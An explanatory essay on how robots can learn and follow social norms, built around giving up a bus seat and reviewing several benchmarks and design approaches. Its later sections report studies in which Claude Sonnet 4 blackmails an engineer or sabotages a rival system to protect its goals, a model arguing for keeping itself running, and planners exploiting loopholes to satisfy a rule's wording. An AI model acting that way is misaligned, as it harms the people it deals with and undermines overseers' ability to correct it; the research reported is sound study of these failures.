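A planner that breaks a norm may not know it, or may know it and not connect it with the scene. To separate these explanations, Zhao and colleagues kept Gemini 3 Pro as the planner and varied what the prompt added to the goal:

| Added to the goal | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| A broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
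| The specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A cue written by another model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

For the elder task, the description mentioned an elderly person with the agent and a limited resting place nearby. The planner's picture already showed both. Adding such descriptions tripled compliance across the eleven tasks, almost to the level reached when the planner was given the rule. The five general norms barely helped. A search program picked them from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 norms for everyday situations, as the best matches for the task, the place and the visible objects.

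So Gemini 3 Pro mostly had the knowledge it needed, and the objects were in plain view. But unprompted, it failed to treat an old woman and a bench as relevant to its errand.

This conclusion needs two qualifications. The people who wrote the descriptions knew which norm each scene was about, and recognising that a norm applies is mostly a matter of picking out the facts that bear on it. Some descriptions also came close to stating the norm. The one for private rooms, for example, told the planner to consider whether it should enter. The figure of 67.1 per cent therefore describes results obtained after someone had already picked out the relevant facts.

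The result for general norms is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody checked whether the five norms were relevant. If the search returned advice about shopping centres when the planner was beside a bench, ignoring it was reasonable. Retrieval worked better in *EgoNormia*, where Rezaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five most similar cases. Its score rose from 39.8 to 49.2 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent when the cases were chosen at random. The similar cases were an unusually good match because they came from the same benchmark as the questions. Still, a designer using retrieval for the seat norm would probably do better to store specific cases, such as a passenger on a full tram standing up for a woman with a stick, than general statements about respect for age.

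### How the planners failed

Zhao and colleagues had a language model sort the failures into four types. On the shopping trip, they might look like this:

- **Norm inference:** the planner sits down and shows no sign of having thought about its grandparent.
- **Cue to action:** it has the information it needs but acts on it wrongly, for example by sitting down first and then offering the bench.
- **Perception:** it mistakes a person, object or place, and offers the bench to a stranger.
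- **Goal–norm trade-off:** it pursues either the goal or the norm at the other's expense.

When given only the goal, the planner failed to infer the norm in 47.3 per cent of all trials. The specific rule cut this to 12.5 per cent, but trade-offs rose from 6.8 to 21.9 per cent. In one task, the planner is lost and has to ask for directions without interrupting people who are talking. With the rule, it complied more often, but the share of trials in which it also got its directions fell from 56.0 to 42.7 per cent. In half of all trials, it did not interrupt the conversation but did not ask the person standing alone either. A robot with this fault might follow the seat norm on a bus so cautiously that it never gets its frail owner a seat.

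The labels are only approximate. A human reviewer agreed with 97 of 120, and could see the label before judging it.

### A model that writes its own reminders

The last line of the comparison comes from NormPredictor, a small model that takes the picture and the goal as input and writes a short cue for the planner. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 1,100 generated pictures, 100 for each task. GPT-5.4 was given the norm and wrote two sentences about each picture, and people screened the results. In one example, the text describes two people talking on a waterfront path while a third stands alone by the railing, and ends with the recommendation that the lost traveller ask the third.

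NormPredictor identified the right norm in 67.3 per cent of the 550 test scenes, and its cues more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's compliance. When Zhao and colleagues hid the picture from NormPredictor but still showed it to the planner, the share of trials in which the planner both reached its goal and followed the norm fell to 15.8 per cent, below the 19.5 per cent without any cue. Cues that don't fit the scene can therefore make the planner perform worse than it would with no cues.

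For the elder task, NormPredictor identified the norm in every scene, and the planner succeeded in 74 per cent of them. For private rooms, NormPredictor identified the norm in 94 per cent of scenes, but the planner succeeded in only 16 per cent. The cue lets the planner recognise a norm, but doesn't give it the separate skill of acting on the norm without abandoning the errand.

The training pictures differed from the test scenes but covered the same eleven tasks, so NormPredictor only had to identify which of the eleven a scene showed. This is much like the context route of Malle and colleagues, with a very short list of contexts. A full bus was not among them, and the experiment doesn't show what NormPredictor would write about one.

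*NormAct* as a whole has similar limits. Its scenes are simulated and short, the planner never has to control a body or cope with blurred camera images, and each scene ran once per planner and prompt. It has no human scores for comparison, although people also forget norms such as putting a mop back. Stronger models have come out since, so the exact percentages may already be out of date. The comparison between prompts is more likely to hold up than the scores, because only the prompt changed.

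### Reading real scenes

Simulated people are easy to tell apart and stand where the designer put them. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 60 clips that remote-controlled robots filmed in crowds on a university campus, with an average of between six and seven people per scene. Its 4,968 questions cover where people were, how they were moving, and whether they and the robot were affecting each other. At least five people answered each question, and a model's score is the share of them who gave the same answer as the model, averaged over the questions. If four out of five people think a pedestrian is in the robot's way, "yes" earns 0.8 and "no" earns 0.2.

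| Who answered | Positions | Movement | Interaction | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most common human answer | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| o4-mini, the best model overall | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| An average person | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Because people disagree, even a perfect guesser could score only 0.74. The best model did about as well as one ordinary respondent, but it scored lower than a set of simple rules based on people's tracked positions. Models also answered the questions about interaction better when Munje and colleagues gave them better information about positions and movement. Whether somebody is standing next to an occupied seat is mainly a matter of position, so on a bus a tracker and some simple geometry may detect it as reliably as a large model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer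 ones may have closed the gap.

Seeing the facts still leaves the planner to think of something to do about them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, removed the list of options that *EgoNormia* had provided. A model watches about five seconds of first-person video and proposes its own next actions, with the visible facts and the reasons behind each. The main score compares the answer with the annotations that people made for 190 clips:

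R = (A · F · S)^(1/3)

Here A measures agreement on the actions, F measures agreement on the facts, and S measures whether the right facts and reasons support the right action. Because the score multiplies the three, a model can't score well by naming a sensible action for irrelevant reasons. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the twelve models, at 0.385. It did best on facts (0.423) and worst on actions (0.368), as did most of the other models. In a badminton clip, the person wearing the camera holds out the shuttlecock to a player nearby. Qwen3-VL-8B proposed serving it over the net, and gave reasons about keeping the rally going.

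These scores measure agreement with annotators' answers, which is different from how often a model behaves well. When three people each gave one action for 30 of the clips, their average agreement with the annotations was only 0.257, so a reasonable action can easily be missing from the list. Reviewers also often disagreed with the answer key of *EgoNormia*, which they thought gave too little weight to safety and coordination. Li and colleagues give the example of a person mowing a lawn. The answer in the key is to clear up the grass, but their own annotators recommend finishing the strip. Some of the 39-point gap between people and Gemini 2.5 Flash may therefore be due to the key.

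### Copying the other passengers

Later models do better on *EgoNormia*, but what other people are doing can easily mislead them. In *EgoGapBench*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash 543 *EgoNormia* questions in which somebody else was in view, and it chose the right action in 66.9 per cent of them. When they replaced the fifth option, "none of the above", with something another person in the scene was doing, accuracy fell to 32.4 per cent, and the model chose the other person's action more than half the time. Using an action from an unrelated video instead lowered accuracy only to 62.6 per cent, so the extra option alone doesn't explain the drop.

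Their own benchmark has 1,000 questions about ordinary photographs. One photograph shows a baseball game from the umpire's position behind home plate. When asked what it should do next, Qwen3.5 chose to get ready to hit the ball, as the batter in front of it was doing. GPT-5.4 answered 66.1 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 94.5 per cent for a person who tried 200 of them. The model was right 94.3 per cent of the time when the best response was to watch or wait, but only 50.9 per cent of the time when the best response was to act.

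A robot on a full bus is in this position, because every seated passenger it can see is staying put and the norm requires it to do something different. Jung and colleagues deliberately chose actions that only one person can perform, so copying was always a mistake in their tests, whereas copying other passengers on a bus is often good manners. Nobody has tested the same models on bus seats. But Malle and colleagues suggest that robots confirm norms in general by watching whether others follow them, and a designer should be wary of using this method for the seat norm, because on most buses the robot will mainly see people staying seated.

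### Triggers for the seat rule

If a robot already has Version 5 in its software, its designer doesn't have to hope that the planner will think of it. A few easily detected events can start the check:

```
WHEN the robot is about to sit down
OR   the bus has just let passengers on
OR   somebody comes to stand near the robot
THEN list who is standing and which seats are free,
     check Version 5 for each person standing,
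     and give the planner both results before it acts
```

The first trigger works even on an empty bus, where it lets the planner choose a seat that nobody is likely to need. The third also works in a waiting room, without anyone having to list the seat norm for that setting. But it would go off in the classroom too, so the robot still needs to know enough about its surroundings not to offer the teacher a seat.

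The list of people and seats serves the same purpose as the descriptions in *NormAct*, but a program writes it, so it will contain mistakes that a human author would not make. The planner may also fail to act on the list. Gemini 3 Pro broke the norm in about a third of scenes even with accurate descriptions, so a designer should test whether the planner follows the norm when the triggers are running.

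Triggers also work only for norms that somebody has thought of in advance. A robot with just the trigger for giving up a seat would do so at the right moment, but might then push through the people waiting to board when it gets off the bus.

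## Choosing between written rules, learned behaviour and a combination

Version 5 of the seat rule ends with the robot offering its seat. A robot could satisfy this by asking a woman with a cane "Would you like to sit?" and then staying seated when she says yes. The rule doesn't require it to get up. Human passengers get up without being told because they know the offer is meant to let somebody sit down.

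In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that a rigid interpretation of a norm often misses its spirit, so a machine can follow the wording and still do the wrong thing. They also think that learning from data is inadequate by itself, and they want machines to learn norms by combining data with common-sense inference.

### Adding qualifications

The empty offer is easy to prevent. Under the achievement goal for the seat norm, the robot succeeds only when the passenger is sitting or has declined, so it has to get up if she accepts. But the robot can also reach that goal by making her decline, for example by mumbling the question or asking as the bus pulls in at her stop. A designer who thinks of this can require an audible offer, made in good time, but the robot could still make her decline by offering a seat with a wet umbrella on it.

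Somebody adds each new line to the rule after looking at the result and asking whether it helped the person standing. The rule doesn't include that check, so it can't generate the next line.

The risk of loopholes depends on what carries out the rule. A logical program like the one by Ribino and colleagues gains nothing by keeping the seat, so it will hit a loophole only by accident, and the bus operator can close the few that turn up. A planner trained to finish errands quickly is more likely to find loopholes, because a refused offer takes less time than an accepted one.

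### What watching passengers can't show

A designer might hope to avoid the problem by letting the robot learn from passengers. In the Milan study, somebody offered the woman with the prosthetic belly a seat on 29 of 77 ordinary rides. Perhaps passengers owe a pregnant woman a seat but often fail to notice her. Or perhaps they owe her nothing, and on some rides somebody feels kind. Either account can predict offers on about 38 per cent of rides. Bayes' rule shows what follows:

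odds of a duty after watching = odds before × P(data | duty) / P(data | kindness)

If both accounts predict the data equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, whether the robot watches 77 rides or 77,000. With more rides, the robot can estimate the rate of offering more precisely, but it still can't tell whether offering was obligatory or just what some people preferred.

The robot could also learn the wrong condition. Passengers in Milan offered pregnant women a seat more often when someone dressed as Batman was on board, so a system that only looked for patterns might learn that the obligation applies mainly when Batman is there.

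People's reactions provide some of the missing information. Passengers may glare at a man who keeps a seat they think he owes somebody else, but they rarely glare at him for not doing a favour. Suppose that on rides without an offer, somebody visibly objects 10 per cent of the time if there is a duty and 1 per cent of the time if there isn't (invented figures). One objection then multiplies the odds of a duty by ten, while a ride without an objection multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. In Milan, there were 48 rides without an offer. If nobody had objected on any of them, the odds would have fallen to about a hundredth of what they were.

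That conclusion would be badly wrong on a line where passengers disapprove in silence. Many people in Anchor Hanover's survey felt guilty about not offering a seat, which a camera can't record.

### Learning from feedback

A robot could use reinforcement learning instead of watching others. It would try actions, people would score the results, and it would come to favour the actions that scored highest. Arnold and Scheutz doubt that this is enough for robots that deal with people in real time.

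The seat norm gives some reason to doubt that a robot can learn social norms well from ratings or trial and error. A passenger who gives the robot one star may mean that it got up too slowly, spoke too loudly or made her feel old. A single number doesn't distinguish these, so the robot may change the wrong thing. The rating may also come from the robot's owner, who enjoyed the ride, and not from the man it left standing, who has already got off. And a robot that learns by trial and error has to leave some frail people standing before it learns to give up its seat.

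Better feedback, such as the players' corrections in the Norm Learning Game of Malle and colleagues, answers part of this.

### Norms that people have already written down

Written sources provide much of the evidence that observing a metro carriage does not. When people complain about rude passengers, ask for advice or tell each other off, they state what they think others owe them.

Researchers have gathered such statements into large collections. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two. Social Chemistry 101 pairs everyday situations with rules of thumb written by people, and NormBank organises norms by social and cultural context. A designer can train a model on these collections or search them for norms that the design team never thought of. Language models, which have learned from far more text, can also suggest a norm for a situation that no collection lists, such as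 a funicular with one folding seat.

This weakens the argument from observation. A language model has learned from what people say they demand of each other as well as from descriptions of what they do, and the 77 rides don't show those demands. Learning from them helps explain why the models that Chowdhury and colleagues tested could usually tell whether a character in a story had broken the seat norm.

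Text also has gaps, because people have little reason to write down a norm that everybody around them follows, and some communities write much less than others. A model may also fail to apply a norm it has learned, as the planners in *NormAct* did in three-quarters of trials without a reminder. If a norm is local and nobody has written about it, the model has to learn it on the spot.

### Learning an unfamiliar norm

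To test that last ability, Li and colleagues built NormGym, a simulated grid world with ten layouts, including a café, a library and a post office. A language model controls a newcomer with a simple errand, such as taking a seat and then leaving by a door. Simple programs control the other agents, most of which follow a norm that the newcomer doesn't know. When an agent breaks the norm, a red X visible to everyone appears on that agent for one step.

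The 50 norms are arbitrary so that a model can't recall them from its training. They cover where agents may go and how they may move, queue, and share seats and space. In one community, agents must fill the seats from left to right, while in another, those in orange shirts sit at the top left.

The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm, and writes down its best guess at each step. It then takes its final guess into new episodes, where the shortest route to the goal always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes the errand without a single violation:

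| Newcomer | All norms, same layout | All norms, new layout | Seat and space norms, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 84.8% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 67.0% |

The human figures overstate typical human performance, because they take the best performance on each of 25 norms. The errands themselves were easy, and Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7 per cent of its goals on the familiar layout. The models had difficulty discovering the norm, since GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when it was given the norm. This is a good reason to write down any norm that is already known.

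The models' guesses about the norm improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps it saw 173 moves that contradicted this guess, none of which drew a red X, but it changed the guess only after drawing a red X itself. A robot learning to give up its seat this way would first have to leave several unsteady passengers standing.

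Another experiment bears on the difference between a duty and a preference. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its score stayed at 100 per cent for six of the eight. So a machine can sometimes tell what people merely do from what they demand, provided it can see the sanctions. In NormGym the sanctions are immediate, public and always correct, whereas on a bus the only sanction may be weak and delayed, such as a sigh two stops later.

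Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same kind. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7 per cent at best, and it still learned almost nothing from how others behaved. Larger models might gain more from the same training.

NormGym also does not test whether agents can follow the spirit of a norm. A rule about filling seats from left to right has no purpose in that world, so a newcomer that has worked out the wording has nothing more to learn about it. Models already know the wording of the norm about giving up a seat on a bus, but they have difficulty serving its purpose.

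### Rules with adjustable words

Arnold and Scheutz recommend a combination. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) describes one built for conversation with a robot. The system has a central agent that reasons with beliefs, desires and intentions. Other programs handle the camera, speech and posture. Every 0.2 seconds, one program collects their data and turns it into beliefs, such as "a person is visible at a social distance". The central agent checks which obligations and prohibitions apply and chooses a plan, and a language model supplies the robot's words.

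Fuzzy logic can handle vague words because it allows a statement to be partly true. In one example, a distance of two metres is "low" to a degree of 0.8 and "medium" to a degree of 0.2. One rule treats a conversation at low distance as personal, and another has the robot speak quietly in personal situations.

The robot can learn what such words mean locally. Each word has a trapezoid-shaped curve, which is flat at the top over the range where the word fits fully and slopes down on both sides. Suppose a rule says that people keep a medium distance in social situations. Once the robot has enough measurements from social situations, it adjusts the curve for "medium" in three steps:

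1. Stretch the scale so that it covers every distance the robot has measured.
2. Move the middle of the flat top towards the average distance.
3. Widen or narrow the flat top so that its width approaches the standard deviation, which measures how much the distances vary.

In simulations of different societies, the robot learned to behave adequately from relatively little data. The method changes the meaning of words but doesn't add rules, and Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad don't apply it to obligations or prohibitions.

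For the seat norm, it is an advantage that learning can change how the robot interprets the rule but not the duty itself. "Standing near the robot" means something different on a packed metro than on a quiet bus, so the robot should learn its meaning from passengers. But passengers who stay seated can't teach it that it has no duty to get up.

Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tried the system, without the learning, on 25 adults at Delft University of Technology, most of them PhD students or researchers. Each person talked to a Nao robot twice, once with the full system and once with the norms switched off, which left a plain chatbot. They had five tasks:

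| Task | Robot responded correctly, out of 25 people |
|---|---|
| Greet the robot | 24 |
| Put on a captain's hat | 25 |
| Tell it a secret | 18 |
| Show interest in an object | 13 |
| Say goodbye | 16 |

The full system took an average of 1.87 seconds to reply, compared with 1.53 for the chatbot. Participants rated the full system as more sociable and considerate, enjoyed the conversations more and trusted the robot more. But the full system also asked questions, made gestures and started new topics, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from the norms.

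The robot was supposed to salute and speak formally to a captain, and it did so for everyone who put on the captain's hat. It also did so at the wrong moment in 11 cases, sometimes because it had detected the hat lying on the table. The rule tested whether a captain's hat was visible, not whether anybody was wearing it. N3, the post-office rule, had much the same fault, since it only required an old person to be present. In both cases a designer can find the mistake by reading the rule and correct it in one line.

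However, written rules don't make the whole system transparent. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad couldn't tell from the robot's logs why it was sometimes very slow to say goodbye.

### Constitutions for robots

Robots that run on large models can also follow rules written in ordinary language. Researchers call a set of such rules a constitution. The model takes the constitution as input, along with the scene and the instruction, and classifies an action as acceptable or not. This approach also combines written rules with learned behaviour, since people can read and edit the text but a learned model interprets it.

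*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes how to produce constitutions from data instead of starting with abstract laws like Isaac Asimov's. A model that handles text and images takes undesirable situations, writes rules to prevent them and condenses the rules into a shorter list. An automatic procedure then amends the list. These amendments raised one constitution's score on the ASIMOV safety benchmark from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

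The published version of *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* describes a benchmark based on real scenes and hospital injury reports. The best score with a generated constitution was 84.3 per cent, higher than with constitutions written by people or with none, but the robot's judgement still fell short in nearly one case in six.

If applied to buses, this method would probably capture the part of the seat norm that concerns safety. Reports of passengers who fell when a bus braked could easily lead to a rule against leaving unsteady people standing. They would be much less likely to lead to a rule against making a woman of 62 feel old, because that causes no physical injury.

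Newer tests also concentrate on physical safety and on whether a robot stops when it should. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, which measures whether the model that plans a robot's actions refuses unsafe ones, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The announcement gives no scores for the benchmark. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the planning model improved significantly at following safety instructions and in tests involving people close to the robot. Asking for help when uncertain would be useful on a bus, but none of these tests shows whether a robot would give up its seat.

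### Training on reasons

If lists of qualifications can't capture a norm's purpose, designers could try teaching the purpose itself. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach on Anthropic's language models. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail an engineer or sabotage a rival system to protect its goals. Before extra training, the model misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials.

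| Training material | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | About 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises a person who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

The last kind of training worked with 3 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), compared with about 85 million for the line above it. It also carried over better to a broader set of tests, even though the model only gave advice in the training material and had to act in the dilemmas. The quality of the reasons mattered a lot. Misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

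A comparable course for the seat norm might include a passenger who asks, "I've just worked a 12-hour shift and an old man who looks fitter than me got on. Should I stand?" The answers would explain who is at risk on a moving bus, why people can't always see need, and why a robot has a weaker claim to a seat than anyone else. If the result carries over, a robot with this training would be more likely to give up a chair in a clinic than one that had only seen examples on buses. However, the result concerned blackmail, which is very different from giving up a seat, and nobody has tested this approach on a robot's manners.

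A smaller experiment makes the explanation less certain. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model to put the answers to maths questions in a box, then checked whether it boxed answers to other questions. When trained on examples alone, it did so 10.3 per cent of the time. When each training answer began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5 per cent. But a sentence stating only that the question came from a larger set of problems still raised the rate to 62.5 per cent, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. So some of the benefit of adding reasons may not come from their content.

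The researchers also found that models can generalise bad reasons. A model that had learned to explain why its own continued operation matters argued for keeping itself running in new situations, including one where it was a university help-desk assistant and the user had only asked for a short note. A robot trained by its owner on explanations of why the owner's comfort comes first might likewise apply them in situations far removed from bus seating.

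Learned behaviour can also disappear. In another experiment, further training on harmless material erased the behaviour that de la Fuente and Conmy were studying but left the model's general abilities intact. A robot might likewise stop giving up its seat after an update meant to help it fold laundry, and nobody would notice until it stayed seated in front of somebody on crutches. Its operator should therefore repeat the tests of the seat norm after every update.

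### A rule with its purpose attached

A designer can give the robot both the wording and the purpose. Version 6 does this, and sets limits on what the planner may do with the purpose:

```
PURPOSE  people who need or want the seat more than the robot does
         can sit down safely and without embarrassment

IF       the conditions of Version 5 hold for X
THEN     offer the seat to X without giving a reason,
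         and get up as soon as X accepts

LIMITS   the planner may give up the seat when the rule
         does not require it
         the planner may not keep the seat when the rule requires
         an offer, unless a listed exception applies
```

The rule's purpose helps the planner decide what the rule leaves open, such as how loudly to speak and what to do about a wet umbrella. It also covers cases the rule misses. If a man sits down on the bus steps because he feels faint, the rule doesn't apply, because he isn't standing, but the planner can still offer him the seat.

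The limits are deliberately asymmetric because failing to offer a seat can do far more harm than offering one unnecessarily. If the planner could overrule the rule in both directions, it might justify staying seated when the rule calls for an offer.

Version 6 still relies on the planner's judgement. A model checker can test the conditions and the listed exceptions against other rules, but designers have to try the robot with people, especially older and disabled passengers, to find out whether the planner judges embarrassment correctly.

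### Comparing the three

| | Written rules | Learned behaviour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Situations that the designers foresaw | Many more, including some that nobody listed | The rule covers foreseen cases and the model helps with the rest |
| Explanation | The robot can point to the line it applied | The robot can offer a reason, which may not be the real cause | Clear where a line applied, less so where the model judged |
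| Verification | Software can search for conflicts and gaps in advance | Tests can only sample situations | Software can check the rule, but the model needs tests |
| Revision | Somebody edits a line | Developers retrain the model and repeat the tests | Somebody edits the rule and checks that the model follows it |
| Typical failure | The robot keeps the letter and misses the purpose | The robot knows the norm but doesn't use it, or copies people who break it | The model misreads the rule or the scene |

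*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* argues that a system with explicit norms can refer to them to justify an action, even when two norms conflict. A system that has only learned which action to choose can't give a genuine explanation, because it has no representation of the conflict. Unlike such a system, a language model can describe the conflict very well, but its description may have little to do with what made it act. A passenger who complains that a robot kept its seat deserves the actual reason, and a log of the rule the robot applied is more likely to contain it.

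A written rule alone is enough for a simple robot that has no owner on board and can stand safely. The robot only has to leave its seat whenever somebody is standing, which takes almost no judgement. A language model would add new ways to fail and very little benefit.

Learned behaviour alone is suitable for deciding how to offer a seat. The phrasing, whether a first "no" is final and how close to stand all vary from place to place, and mistakes are mostly just awkward. Learned behaviour alone is a poor way to decide whether a frail passenger gets a seat, since planners often overlook norms they know, and the passengers around them usually stay seated.

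A combination of written rules and learned behaviour is best for a robot with competing duties, such as one that travels with an injured owner on buses, trains and ferries. The robot will meet situations that no designer has listed, so it needs a learned model's broad knowledge. But the duty to give up a seat should remain a written rule, so that the bus operator can check it, older passengers can object to it, and an update to the robot's other skills can't remove it unnoticed.
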